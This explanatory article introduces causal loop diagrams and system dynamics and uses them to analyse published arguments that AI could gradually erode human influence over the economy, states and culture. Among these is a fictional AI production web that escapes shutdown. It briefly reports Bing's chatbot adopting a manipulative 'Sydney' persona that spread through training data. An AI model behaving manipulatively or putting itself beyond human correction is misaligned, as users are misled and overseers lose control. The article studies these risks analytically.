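# Causal loop diagrams and system dynamics models of gradual human disempowerment by AI

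## What are causal loop diagrams and system dynamics models?

A causal loop diagram uses signed arrows between variables to show feedback loops, where a chain of cause and effect leads back to its starting point. A system dynamics model is a computer simulation of such loops, usually at the level of a whole firm, industry or society. It adds quantities that accumulate, the rates at which they change, and the delays between causes and effects. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded the field in the 1950s. Its best-known model is the one of world population and industry that Meadows, Meadows and colleagues presented in *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

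Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrast it with the sudden takeover that most accounts of AI risk describe. They argue that institutions serve people tolerably well today partly because those institutions need human labour and thought, and that this protection would weaken as AI became a cheaper substitute. They also argue that the losses may reinforce one another. For example, companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the gains on shaping policy and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. The hypothesis is disputed, for example in the recent critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Processes that reinforce one another form closed chains of cause and effect, which are hard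 to analyse in prose. Two such processes may keep accelerating, level off or settle into a harmless state, depending on how strong each link is, how long it takes to act and what counteracts the processes.

### Links and loops

Each arrow in a causal loop diagram has a sign, called its link polarity. Other things equal, a plus means that the effect moves in the same direction as the cause, and a minus means that it moves in the opposite direction. A plus does not mean that the change is good. In *System Dynamics Modeling*, Sterman (2001) defines a plus to mean that a rise in the cause lifts the effect above the level it would otherwise have had, so the effect may still fall if something else lowers it by more.

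*Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics* (Forrester, 2009) describes the simplest loop, a person filling a glass of water. The wider the gap between the water level and the level she wants, the further she opens the tap (plus). The more water flows, the higher the level (plus). The higher the level, the smaller the gap (minus). Because the loop has an odd number of minus links (one), it is a balancing loop, which counteracts change.

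Suppose an office hands part of its drafting to an AI system. More delegation leaves staff with less practice (minus). More practice gives them more skill (plus). More skill gives them less reason to delegate (minus). The number of minus links is even, so the loop is reinforcing, which means it amplifies a change in either direction. If the office delegates a little more, staff lose skill and it delegates more still, and the reverse happens if it delegates a little less. These three links are assumptions made for illustration, and each would need its own evidence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related loop called "anticipatory disinvestment", in which the mere expectation of automation leads firms and individuals to invest less in human abilities, which makes automation more likely and more necessary.

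Counting the minus links in a loop is quick, but it can give the wrong answer if an arrow is mislabelled. In The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, Sterman prefers the slower method of imagining a small change in any variable and tracing its effects around the loop back to that variable. He also gives some rules that matter a good deal for diagrams about society.

- An arrow whose sign seems to depend on circumstances usually hides two pathways, and the modeller should draw both. A higher price brings in more revenue per sale and also loses sales. Delegation might likewise reduce practice and free time for training, and a single arrow from delegation to skill would hide that.
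- Arrows stand for causes only. Ice-cream sales and murders rise together in hot weather, but nobody should draw an arrow between them.
- Every balancing loop has a goal, such as the desired water level, and it helps to write the goal into the diagram. People can then ask who sets it and whether it drifts. An office that corrects its AI system's errors down to a tolerable rate has a balancing loop, but the loop protects less if the tolerable rate creeps upward.

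Causal graphs in statistics are normally acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows returns to its start, whereas causal loop diagrams are meant to show the paths that do. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) gives the example of lending based on credit scores. Borrowers who get loans can build a credit record and qualify for further loans, which forms a reinforcing loop. Once a balancing loop cuts some groups off from loans, the same reinforcing loop limits their chances of building credit at all.

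### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is a rate that adds to it or subtracts from it. The water in a bathtub is a stock, and the water running in through the tap and out through the drain are flows. Forrester holds that every system consists of only these two kinds of variable. He compares them to a company's accounts, where the balance sheet lists stocks and the profit and loss statement lists flows. Stocks need not be physical. Forrester also counts a person's reputation and the level of frustration in a group as stocks.

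The stock at the end of a period equals the stock at the start, plus what flowed in, minus what flowed out. People are bad at this arithmetic, even though it is simple. Sterman reports that graduate students at an elite business school averaged 46% on a task in which they saw the inflow and outflow of a bathtub and had to sketch the amount of water in it.

Skill behaves like the water. Suppose a firm has 100 experienced reviewers, loses eight a year to retirement and trains eight replacements. AI then takes over the junior work that people used to learn on, and the firm trains only three a year. After five years it has 75 reviewers. If it then goes back to training eight a year, the number stays at 75. To get back to 100, the firm has to train more reviewers than it loses for years.

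Stocks are one source of delay because they take time to fill and drain. Meadows and colleagues simulated a world that starts cutting its use of the pesticide DDT in 1970 and reaches zero in 2000. The amount of DDT in fish keeps rising for more than ten years after the cuts begin and returns to its 1970 level only in 1995. A society that waits for visible harm before acting will therefore see the harm grow for some time afterward.

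### What the loops do over time

A reinforcing loop on its own produces exponential growth. Meadows and colleagues give the example of $100 in a bank account at 7% interest, which grows to $107 after one year and $114.49 after two because the interest also earns interest. The doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so this balance doubles in about ten years. The same kind of loop can also drive a decline, in which each loss causes another.

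A balancing loop on its own produces goal-seeking behavior, in which a system changes quickly when it is far from its goal and more slowly as it gets closer. For example, a person filling a glass turns the tap down as the glass fills.

Put the two together and the usual result is S-shaped growth. Sterman works through the spread of a new product. Adopters talk to people who have not yet adopted, some of those adopt, and there are then more adopters to talk (reinforcing). Each adoption also leaves fewer people to persuade (balancing). His equation, in words, is

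adoptions per year = potential adopters × contacts each has per year × share of the population that has adopted × chance that a contact with an adopter persuades.

In an invented example with 1,000 firms, each adopter has ten contacts a year with other firms and a one-in-ten chance of persuading each non-adopter it contacts. With 10 adopters, about 10 firms adopt per year. With 500 adopters, the rate is 250. With 990, it is about 10 again, because hardly any firms are left to persuade. Adoption speeds up until half the firms have adopted, then slows. At the halfway point loop dominance shifts, which means the balancing loop takes over from the reinforcing loop as the main cause of the curve's shape, even though the structure of the system hasn't changed. An observer who watched only the yearly totals in the first half of the curve would see them climb and could easily miss the coming slowdown.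 But new adoptions per existing adopter would already be falling, from about one a year at the start to one half at the midpoint.

When the balancing loop acts late, the system overshoots its goal or swings around it. In Forrester's example, a factory's managers hire when inventory is low, and the larger workforce raises production. By the time inventory reaches its target, the workforce is larger than sales require, so inventory keeps climbing until managers lay people off, and it later falls too low. This loop has two stocks, inventory and workforce, and the same structure as a swinging pendulum. Sterman (2002), in *System Dynamics*, traces stop-and-go traffic and the semiconductor industry's booms and busts to similar delays, in which people keep correcting after they have corrected enough. An office that delegates until errors become visible would be in a similar position if its older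 staff, who learned the work by hand, were quietly catching the errors. By the time they retired, the office would have delegated more than it would have chosen to if it had seen the errors sooner.

In a worse form of overshoot, which modellers call overshoot and collapse, the excess destroys part of what sustained the system. For example, deer without predators can overgraze their range and erode the soil, and the land then supports fewer deer than before.

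### Two valleys and a ridge

Arguments about lock-in need three more terms, which can be illustrated by a ball on ground with two valleys and a ridge between them. The left valley represents an organization whose staff are skilled and delegate little. In the right valley, the same staff delegate nearly everything and could do little of it alone.

A bistable system has two stable end states, and its starting point determines which one it reaches. The system is like a ball on a landscape with two valleys separated by a ridge. The crest of the ridge is the basin boundary, and the ball rolls into the valley on whichever side of the crest it starts. The boundary is a point when a single number describes the system's state, and a line across the map of possible combinations when it takes two numbers, such as skill and delegation. The ball rolls back after a small push away from the bottom of either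 valley, but a push past the crest sends it into the other valley, even if the push then stops.

Tilting the ground illustrates hysteresis. Suppose cheaper AI tilts it to the right, and the left valley disappears when the price falls to 40. The ball then rolls into the right valley. If the price goes back up to 50, the left valley exists again, but the ball stays in the right one. It returns only when the right valley disappears, at a price of, say, 90. Because the threshold for return differs from the threshold for entry, reversing the cause does not necessarily reverse the effect. At any price between 40 and 90, the ball can be in either valley, depending on its history.

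Slow recovery is easy to mistake for a second stable state. Sterman notes that doing something and undoing it can take very different amounts of time. For example, the nuclear powers made more than 250 tons of weapons-grade plutonium during the 50 years of the Cold War, and its half-life is about 24,000 years. A skill may take ten years to rebuild, but if it does return once the pressure ends, the system had only one stable state. Even a system with a reinforcing loop may have only one stable state, because opposing forces can outweigh the loop if its links are weak.

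### From factories to World3

Forrester's first case came from General Electric, where managers in the 1950s could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell in a three-year cycle. Calculating by hand, he showed that the company's own rules for hiring and layoffs were enough to produce the cycle, even without the wider business cycle. This led to the field's guiding idea that the structure of a system generates much of its behaviour.

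In 1970 the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and civil servants, wanted a way to study global problems together. Forrester built a prototype model for the group and published it in *World Dynamics* (1971). It had five stocks covering population, capital, agriculture, resources and pollution. A team under Dennis Meadows at MIT developed the prototype into World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*.

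Two reinforcing loops drive growth in World3: people have children who grow up to have children, and factories produce the equipment for more factories. Deaths balance the first loop, and the wearing out of capital balances the second. Food, non-renewable resources and pollution link population and capital. For instance, more people means less food per person, which raises mortality and so reduces the population. Meadows and colleagues listed about a hundred causal links among the five main quantities. They then put numbers on each link, ran the whole model, and tested how policies would change the result. Where they had little data, they guessed and checked how much the guess mattered. Nobody knew how far global pollution shortens lives, for example, so they tried several curves, found that the choice made no substantial difference to how the model behaved overall, and kept a conservative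 one.

Their "standard run" assumes no great change in human values or in how the world system works. It ends in overshoot and collapse, as industry has to put more and more of its capital into extracting scarcer resources. Runs with other assumptions ended differently. Herrington, writing for the Club of Rome (2022), contrasts the standard run with a "stabilised world" in which living standards stay high. The 1972 team presented the runs as conditional scenarios showing modes of behaviour, such as growth, oscillation or collapse, and called them predictions only in the most limited sense. Similarly, one can know that a ball thrown upward will slow, turn and fall without knowing how high it will go. The book's opening pages make the stronger claim that if growth trends continue unchanged, "the most probable result" is a sudden decline in population and industrial capacity.

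The World3 team left social factors such as peace, stability and education largely outside the model because it judged them too hard to assess, but a model of disempowerment by AI would consist mostly of such factors. The team also held that loop structure matters more than exact numbers, since even large changes in the data rarely changed the model's overall pattern of behaviour. This argument is weaker for a system with two stable states, where a modest change in a number can change which state the system moves towards.

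### Three grades of modelling

Work in this tradition comes in three grades, which support different conclusions.

Qualitative work stops at the diagram. For example, *Artificial intelligence and the transformation of higher education institutions* (2024) presents a causal loop diagram of AI's effects on a university, drawn from the literature and the authors' own knowledge of the field, then revised in rounds and shown to experts for comment. The diagram is an organized set of hypotheses about which loops exist. Expert agreement makes its arrows more credible but doesn't show which loop is stronger.

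Semi-quantitative models add rough magnitudes to the diagram. The modeller rates each link weak, medium or strong, or places it on a scale from 0 to 1, and a computer passes changes along the arrows in repeated rounds. This lets the modeller compare influences, but a value of 0.6 for trust has no unit, and a round of calculation doesn't necessarily correspond to a month or a year.

A full simulation specifies every stock, flow and delay in equations, with starting values and parameters that the modeller takes from data, analogy or expert judgement. Sterman simulates his adoption model and compares the results with the actual spread of a new computer. He says simulation is necessary because people can work out a single loop by thinking about it, but their intuition generally fails when several loops interact. The model in Forrester's *World Dynamics* has only five stocks, yet he says nobody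 can foresee its behaviour from its diagram or even from its equations.

Forrester gives an example from his own model of a city. He added a job-training programme that cost nothing and always turned unskilled workers into skilled ones, and unemployment in the model rose. It took him a day to find out why. Businesses had stopped doing the training themselves, the extra skilled workers pushed up unemployment among the skilled and some slid back into the unskilled pool, and the programme's fame drew job-seekers from other cities. When he showed the result to a group from Boston business and politics, one of them remarked that Detroit had the country's best training programme and its fastest-rising unemployment. That anecdote does not show that training raised unemployment in Detroit. The simulation showed only that the assumptions Forrester already held implied a result he had not expected.

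## Which feedback loops are said to reduce human influence as AI spreads?

Several authors have tried to explain how one loss of human influence could lead to another. Kulveit and colleagues' January 2025 account is a good starting point because it considers the economy, culture and states together, and some later authors build on it. Their argument consists of six claims.

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
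2. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate acts such as voting and boycotts, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one can cause a loss in another.
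6. If the losses go far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may even struggle to survive.

The paper by Kulveit and colleagues includes a diagram of how the economy, culture and states influence one another, and an appendix describes the six links. For example, companies lobby governments, and governments regulate companies. The descriptions don't give the links plus or minus signs, as a causal loop diagram would. Signs would be hard to add, because Kulveit and colleagues hold that each influence can help or harm people. A state, for instance, can use its power over the economy to protect workers or to seize their property.

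A signed map therefore needs narrower variables, such as "legal protection of human work" instead of "state power". The five main loops below use such variables. Their signs, and several of the links needed to close the loops, are reconstructed from the paper's prose.

### Competition to delegate

delegation → (+) cost and speed advantage of firms that delegate → (+) pressure on firms that hold back → (+) delegation

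Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand substantial control to AI. They argue that a firm can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train, so investors have reason to prefer firms that rely on AI. Firms that employ people must also comply with minimum wages and safety rules and make social security contributions, but they face few equivalent costs for AI. States face similar pressure from military and economic rivals.

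Suppose every firm in a trade has people review each job and charges 100. One firm drops the review, charges 80 and takes customers from the others, so they do the same. Market shares return to where they started, but a firm that brought the review back would have to charge 100 against rivals charging 80. The competition that pushed firms to delegate now discourages them from reversing it. The example assumes that customers will not pay extra for the review and that the errors it used to catch cost the firms little.

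*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, adds a feedback loop based on how companies choose trading partners. In its fictional story, the most automated companies negotiate and deliver fastest, so they prefer to deal with one another. Each company that automates gives its partners more reason to do the same. Eventually companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing supply one another with everything they need, forming a "production web". Life improves in almost every country at first. Later the web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and by then people depend on it too heavily to shut it down easily.

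The production web is closed in the sense that goods circulate among the companies without human input, which differs from the sense in which a feedback loop is closed. The companies therefore no longer need people as workers or customers, which removes one incentive to look after them. Law and company boards could still restrain the companies, but in the story these restraints fail because auditors cannot follow the records and people cannot agree on when to intervene.

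Neither paper measures the competitive pressure. A rise in adoption alone would not show it, because firms adopt useful tools even without that pressure. Better evidence would show that firms that hold back lose customers or investors to firms that delegate, or that firms delegate more than they would if their rivals also held back. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) cites a study in which university students were more likely to hand work to ChatGPT when they were overloaded and short of time. That supports a link from pressure to delegation, but the pressure came from deadlines rather than competition between firms.

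### Loss of human skill

delegation → (+) expected automation → (−) investment in human skill → (+) human skill → (−) AI's advantage over people → (+) delegation

Kulveit and colleagues describe this anticipatory disinvestment, but the intermediate steps, through the stock of skill and AI's relative advantage, are reconstructed. The loop is reinforcing because it has an even number of minus links, in this case two.

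A mistaken forecast can also drive this loop. If students avoid translation because they expect machines to take it over, there will be fewer translators in ten years, and buyers may turn to machines even if they have hardly improved. The same expectation moves money into AI development, which directly increases AI's advantage.

Krook describes a shorter loop in which people who hand decisions to AI lose the ability to make them and then rely on AI more. He takes the reinforcing step from the Theory of Technology Dominance, in which firms adopt a technology for its efficiency, workers lose the skills it replaces, and that loss makes them rely on it more. How much AI use erodes skill has to be measured separately. Krook cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers who reported less mental effort when using AI, but this is only indirect evidence about skill.

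In Krook's scenario, the AI acts in people's best interests and makes better decisions than they would. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a judge transfers a person's decisions to a guardian. His conclusion depends on both the loop and the moral premise that no benefit can compensate for lost autonomy. Someone who rejects that premise could accept every link in the loop and still welcome the outcome. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and many people would give up driving for that. He also assumes one of the loop's links, that people will delegate more as AI improves, so his argument is not evidence for that link.

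Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, applies a similar loop to governments and puts it into equations. The story begins with AI systems that choose what people see and favour whatever holds their attention. Visible crises then crowd out slower dangers, careful deliberation looks too slow, and officials hand decisions to AI. Their institutions lose the capacity to question its recommendations, so they delegate still more. In words, the central equation is

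capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused).

In another equation, delegation rises with public attention to crises and falls with capacity. If delegation stays constant, an institution that delegates half its decisions and keeps exercising its judgement loses 4% of its capacity a year, or half in about 17 years. An institution that delegates everything and exercises no judgement loses 17% a year, or half in less than four years.

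The term in brackets can never exceed one, so capacity can at best stay level, and it falls whenever an institution delegates anything. Sahoo reports that the point of no return arrives after 8 to 50 years, depending on the two rates, and treats the fact that the endpoint stays the same as the rates vary as a sign that the result is robust, but the equation would produce decline with any positive rates.

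Sahoo also says the model is bistable, but a second stable state would need a force that restores capacity after a small loss, and the equation has none. The equation also cannot produce the recovery that Sahoo reports under a full set of reforms.

Sahoo argues that lost capacity makes outrage more powerful, which would close a larger loop, but the model treats attention to crises as an external input, so it does not include that loop. As a historical check, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007, about 86% of total federal spending, to $92 billion in 2024, about 52%. Those figures imply a federal budget of roughly $175 billion, but the actual budget is in the trillions, so the check gives the model little support.

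### Money and political power

delegation → (+) share of state revenue from AI profits → (−) state's dependence on citizens → (+) citizens' leverage over the state → (+) legal protection of human work → (−) delegation

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have extended rights and education partly because they needed taxpayers, skilled workers and willing soldiers. Their main comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can give their citizens less attention. A state funded by AI profits might behave similarly. It might also automate its police and army, whose members can now refuse orders.

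The comparison with oil states supports the link from revenue to leverage, though those states differ from others in many ways besides revenue. The links from citizens' leverage back to delegation are reconstructed, and they depend on citizens using greater leverage to protect human work. Citizens might instead prefer cheaper goods or better public services.

A related loop runs through corporate wealth:

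delegation → (+) wealth of firms that rely on AI → (+) their influence on policy and opinion → (−) legal protection of human work → (−) delegation

Kulveit and colleagues describe almost all of this loop, but they refer to policy in general where the map refers to legal protection. Their historical example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. Critch and Russell make a similar point about oil companies that interfered with regulation. Both cases show that a wealthy industry can obstruct rules that threaten it, but not how much such obstruction would speed up the replacement of workers.

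Humayoon (2025), in *Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies*, a working paper summarized on the European Commission's Futurium website, expects automation to reduce wages and so tax revenue. In this loop, governments respond by cutting staff and automating services, the services deteriorate, and citizens lose the trust that reform would require. This account differs from that of Kulveit and colleagues on whether AI profits will replace the lost taxes on wages. A government that taxes those profits well stays rich and needs its citizens less, while one that taxes them badly still depends on its citizens' wages but can no longer afford to serve them well. Both problems could occur in different countries, but they call for different policies, since a tax on AI profits would ease the problem Humayoon describes and could worsen the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

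Humayoon's summary names nine loops, including ones for energy costs, rote education and dependence on foreign technology. It offers indicators for some of them, such as the wage share of national income, but no data. In the first loop, automation lowers wages (minus), lower wages reduce consumer spending (plus), lower spending reduces firms' revenue (plus), and firms with less revenue automate further to cut costs (minus). This makes the loop reinforcing. But firms with falling revenue also have less money for new systems. If that effect were stronger, the last link would be a plus and the loop would be balancing.

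### Culture and coordination

delegation → (+) AI-made share of culture → (−) people's ability to coordinate → (+) citizens' leverage over the state → (+) legal protection of human work → (−) delegation

Culture in this sense includes news, entertainment, beliefs and everyday conversation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful ideas have always needed human hosts, and that communities which adopted very harmful ones tended to fail. AI could spread such ideas without depending on those communities. It could also quickly test many versions of a message to find the ones that exploit people's weaknesses, leaving societies less time to learn to resist them. Divisive stories can then weaken people's shared sense of reality. States that use AI to influence opinion can also make it harder for citizens to organize against them.

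The path from weaker coordination back to delegation is partly reconstructed, and the sign of the link from AI-made culture to coordination is uncertain. The remedies Kulveit and colleagues suggest include tools for forecasting and collective bargaining, and AI delegates that represent people's interests, all of which would help people coordinate. Under Sterman's rule, the map should show both the pathway that weakens coordination and the one that strengthens it.

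Kulveit and colleagues give a clearer example of feedback within culture itself. AI systems produce text, and later systems trained on that text produce more like it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and manipulative persona called Sydney. Users shared the conversations and newspapers reported on them, so the persona entered the training data for new models. Later models from other companies took on similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent this behaviour, which acts as a balancing loop.

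Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a loop that also affects people's ability to resist. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Both links are positive, so the loop is reinforcing. But the paper also describes people censoring themselves because they might be watched, which means that surveillance reduces open resistance. If the link from surveillance to resistance is negative, the loop is balancing and could settle where surveillance is high and few people object. Democracy would suffer in either case, but only the reinforcing loop would bring visible and growing conflict.

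### The links side by side

A link counts as "measured" if someone has collected data on it, "argued" if an author gives reasons or historical cases for it, and "assumed" if it is there mainly to complete a loop.

| Link | Sign | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation → cost and speed advantage of firms that delegate | + | Kulveit and colleagues; Critch and Russell | Argued |
| That advantage → pressure on firms that hold back | + | Kulveit and colleagues; Critch and Russell | Argued |
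| Pressure → delegation | + | Kulveit and colleagues; Krook | Argued for firms; measured for students under time pressure |
| Delegation → expected automation | + | Reconstructed | Assumed |
| Expected automation → investment in human skill | − | Kulveit and colleagues | Argued |
| Investment in human skill → human skill | + | Reconstructed | Assumed |
| Human skill → AI's advantage over people | − | Reconstructed | Assumed |
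| AI's advantage over people → delegation | + | Kulveit and colleagues; Krook | Argued |
| Delegation → human skill, through disuse | − | Krook; Sahoo | Argued; workers' own reports of effort give indirect data |
| Delegation → share of state revenue from AI profits | + | Kulveit and colleagues | Argued |
| That share → state's dependence on citizens | − | Kulveit and colleagues | Argued, by comparison with oil states |
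| State's dependence on citizens → citizens' leverage | + | Kulveit and colleagues | Argued, from history |
| Citizens' leverage → legal protection of human work | + | Reconstructed | Assumed |
| Legal protection of human work → delegation | − | Kulveit and colleagues | Argued, with doubts about how long it would last |
| Delegation → wealth of firms that rely on AI | + | Kulveit and colleagues | Argued |
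| That wealth → influence on policy and opinion | + | Kulveit and colleagues | Argued, from the tobacco industry |
| That influence → legal protection of human work | − | Kulveit and colleagues | Argued |
| Delegation → AI-made share of culture | + | Kulveit and colleagues | Argued |
| AI-made share of culture → people's ability to coordinate | − | Kulveit and colleagues | Argued; the sign is uncertain |
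| People's ability to coordinate → citizens' leverage | + | Kulveit and colleagues | Argued |

Every loop includes delegation to AI. The loops through state revenue, corporate wealth and culture also include legal protection of human work, so lobbying that weakens this protection would strengthen the effects of delegation in all three. The state revenue and culture loops also include citizens' leverage.

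The loops through politics also share a weakness, because in all of them lost political influence increases delegation only by weakening legal protection. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such protection would hold for long, because they expect companies to evade limits on AI, especially costly ones, and countries that accept limits to lose ground to countries that don't. But if legal protection does little to slow delegation, losing it does little to speed delegation up. Delegation would still reduce people's political influence, but that loss would not cause much further delegation. Competition and lost skill would have to drive the process instead.

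Treating delegation as one variable may also make the loops look more tightly connected than they are. A bank can automate loan decisions without anyone automating novel writing or tax inspections. A more careful diagram would give each sector its own delegation variable, and each link between sectors would need its own argument.

### Why pressure may spread from one system to another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why the economy, the state and culture might fail to keep one another in check, although people usually expect them to. One is that influence between these systems does not inherently favor human interests, so companies can influence citizens through the same channels that citizens use to restrain companies.

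A remedy in one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose people lose their wages and the state supports them by redistributing AI profits. Their incomes recover, but they now rely more on the state to respond to their needs, while the state depends less on them and so has less reason to respond. Similarly, a state that regulates AI-made culture to protect citizens gains power over what they read and believe.

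Human influence could also decline in several systems at once because they all face similar incentives to adopt AI, a common cause that requires no feedback between them. Cheaper AI, for example, could reduce human influence in companies, ministries and newsrooms simultaneously. Simultaneous decline would therefore be weak evidence that the systems were reinforcing one another. Stronger evidence would be a change that began in one system, such as a new law in one country, and was followed by changes in the other systems that similar countries without the law did not experience.

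People may also respond late because conditions seem good. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple simulation in which AI gradually takes over all tasks. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone using wages as a warning sign in that scenario would see improvement for much of the time when action was easiest.

In Kasirzadeh's account, which centres on failed correction, many small AI-related disruptions weaken economic, political and military systems until they can no longer recover, and a further shock then causes collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, the shock is a cyberattack on power grids across three continents. She proposes testing the idea next with system dynamics simulations. Her account suggests that the warning signs would be repeated disruptions and slower recoveries, whereas in the account by Kulveit and colleagues, institutions could run more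 smoothly than ever while needing people less.

Humayoon adds that the loops may use up the resources needed to stop them. For example, redistribution needs tax revenue, and falling wages reduce that revenue just as more people need support. He therefore recommends building a public fund from AI profits early, while government finances and credit markets still work. Otherwise, he expects the process to end in lasting weak demand, low growth and high inequality. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues think the economy could grow rapidly while people lose control of it.

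## What can be concluded from a loop diagram without numbers?

The loop diagrams of disempowerment have signs on their arrows but hardly any numbers. With the signs, a reader can check whether an argument is consistent and find exactly where two people disagree, but signs are rarely enough to predict what will happen.

### What drawing the loops delivers

The Systems Thinker recommends loop diagrams for recording hypotheses quickly, bringing out what team members believe, and communicating feedback. Recording hypotheses matters most here. An author can write that AI profits will make states neglect their citizens and that neglected citizens will then lose their jobs faster, and few readers will ask how the second claim follows from the first. Anyone who draws the argument has to add the missing arrow, from citizens' leverage to legal protection of human work, and can see that this link is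 only assumed.

Drawing the diagram also shows when separate arguments depend on the same thing. The arguments from oil states and from tobacco lobbying look unrelated in prose, but both depend on that protection, so evidence on how much it slows delegation bears on both. The diagram narrows disputes too. Humayoon disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about what automation does to state revenue, and tax data could eventually answer that question country by country.

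In *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics* (1999), the British modeller Geoff Coyle describes a diagram he drew of hospital care for older people with mild psychiatric disorders. Patients came in for a short stay, went home and often needed to return later, but had to wait if the beds were full. The hospital doctors had little idea how many people were waiting, because part of the queue was known only to family doctors, who could see that a patient would soon need a bed. Coyle needed no numbers to see that the hospital doctors lacked the feedback to adjust the length of stay to the number of people waiting. As a partial solution, he proposed that a committee review the waiting lists every quarter and make that adjustment.

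### The same arrows with two sets of strengths

Suppose an office has two loops running through delegation:

delegation → (−) staff skill → (−) delegation

delegation → (+) errors that managers notice → (−) delegation

The loop through skill is reinforcing and the loop through errors is balancing. The office starts with AI doing 100 tasks a month, and because the software keeps improving, managers hand over another 10 tasks every month whatever else happens. Staff who are losing practice pass on further tasks, equal to a percentage *r* of those already delegated. Managers who notice errors take back a percentage *b*. So

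tasks next month = tasks this month + 10 + (*r* − *b*) × tasks this month.

In office A, *r* is 10% and *b* is 5%. In office B the two percentages are swapped.

| Month | Tasks delegated, office A | Tasks delegated, office B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 339 | 146 |
| 24 | 768 | 171 |
| 60 | 5,404 | 195 |

Delegation grows faster and faster in office A but levels off at 200 tasks in office B, where the 10 new tasks delegated each month equal the net 5% that managers take back. A real office would run out of tasks to delegate long before reaching office A's 5,404, and the diagram leaves out this balancing loop too. Because the two offices have identical diagrams and both delegate more every month, an observer couldn't tell them apart from the arrows or the direction of the trend.

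Delays can matter as much as the strengths of the links. Suppose that errors in office B take 18 months to surface and that AI had been doing a steady 100 tasks a month before the example begins. After two years AI does about 314 tasks a month instead of 171, and the number is still rising.

Counting loops doesn't show how a system will behave either, because one strong balancing loop can outweigh five weak reinforcing ones. The count also partly reflects what the modeller was looking for, since people who set out to explain disempowerment naturally draw more loops that drive it than loops that hold it back. Methods for finding the dominant loop start from equations, which a loop diagram doesn't include. *Qualitative Systems Dynamics* (Smith, 2000) is a partial exception. It shows that, in some limited situations, a modeller can draw reliable conclusions about stability after adding extra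 constraints to a diagram.

### Arrows that hide stocks

In 1986 George Richardson, a system dynamics researcher, pointed out that a diagram can also mislead people about what a single arrow means. His *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* illustrates this with a disease from which, for simplicity, nobody recovers. Many diagrams at the time marked an arrow "S" if cause and effect move in the same direction and "O" if they move in opposite directions. The arrow from the infection rate to the number of sick people would get an "S". But late in the epidemic, when few healthy people are left to infect, the infection rate falls while the number of sick people keeps rising, because new infections, however few, can only add to that number.

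The number of sick people is a stock and the infection rate is a flow into it, so a falling infection rate still adds sick people. Someone who reads the arrow between them as a forecast would wrongly expect the number to fall whenever the rate does. Richardson argues that every loop in a complete system dynamics model contains at least one stock, so at least one arrow in every loop has this problem. Counting the minus signs still gives the right polarity for the loop as a whole.

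The arrow from investment in human skill to human skill is easy to misread, because skill can keep growing after investment is cut and keep falling after investment rises. If a firm that loses eight reviewers a year cuts the number it trains from twelve a year to ten, its number of reviewers still grows. If it doubles the number it trains from three a year to six, its number of reviewers still falls. Similarly, a tax that halves the profits of AI companies leaves them richer every year as long as they keep some of what remains, so the money available for lobbying could go on growing.

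Sterman avoids the error by defining a plus sign in terms of what would otherwise have happened. Richardson accepts this but thinks that careful wording hides the real problem, that readers cannot see which variables accumulate. He prefers to let a plus sign mean either "adds to" or "moves in the same direction as", and to draw boxes around the obvious stocks.

Experiments suggest that the boxes alone would not be enough. Booth Sweeney and Sterman found that most graduate students failed the bathtub task described earlier. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each minute of a half-hour. Nearly all could read the graph, with 96% finding the minute when the most people entered and 95% the minute when the most left. But only 44% could tell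 when the most people were in the store, and only 31% when the fewest were.

Finding when the store is fullest takes no arithmetic. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the lines for entries and exits cross. The most common mistake, made by 29% of the students, was to choose the minute when entries exceeded exits by the most. All of them had taken calculus. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people assume that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows.

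People's errors in reasoning about stocks and flows persisted when researchers varied the display, the setting and the incentives. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues, however, that the usual graphs may have hidden how much participants understood. If so, people may reason better than those errors suggest, but loop diagrams still give them no inflow or outflow figures to reason from. A government that slowed the loss of skilled civil servants could easily believe it was rebuilding the civil service, even if more were still leaving than joining.

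### Should modellers put numbers on vague quantities?

If a diagram is not enough to predict the outcome, the natural next step is a simulation, though Coyle asked in 2000 whether some problems are so uncertain that a simulation adds nothing to the diagram or even makes matters worse.

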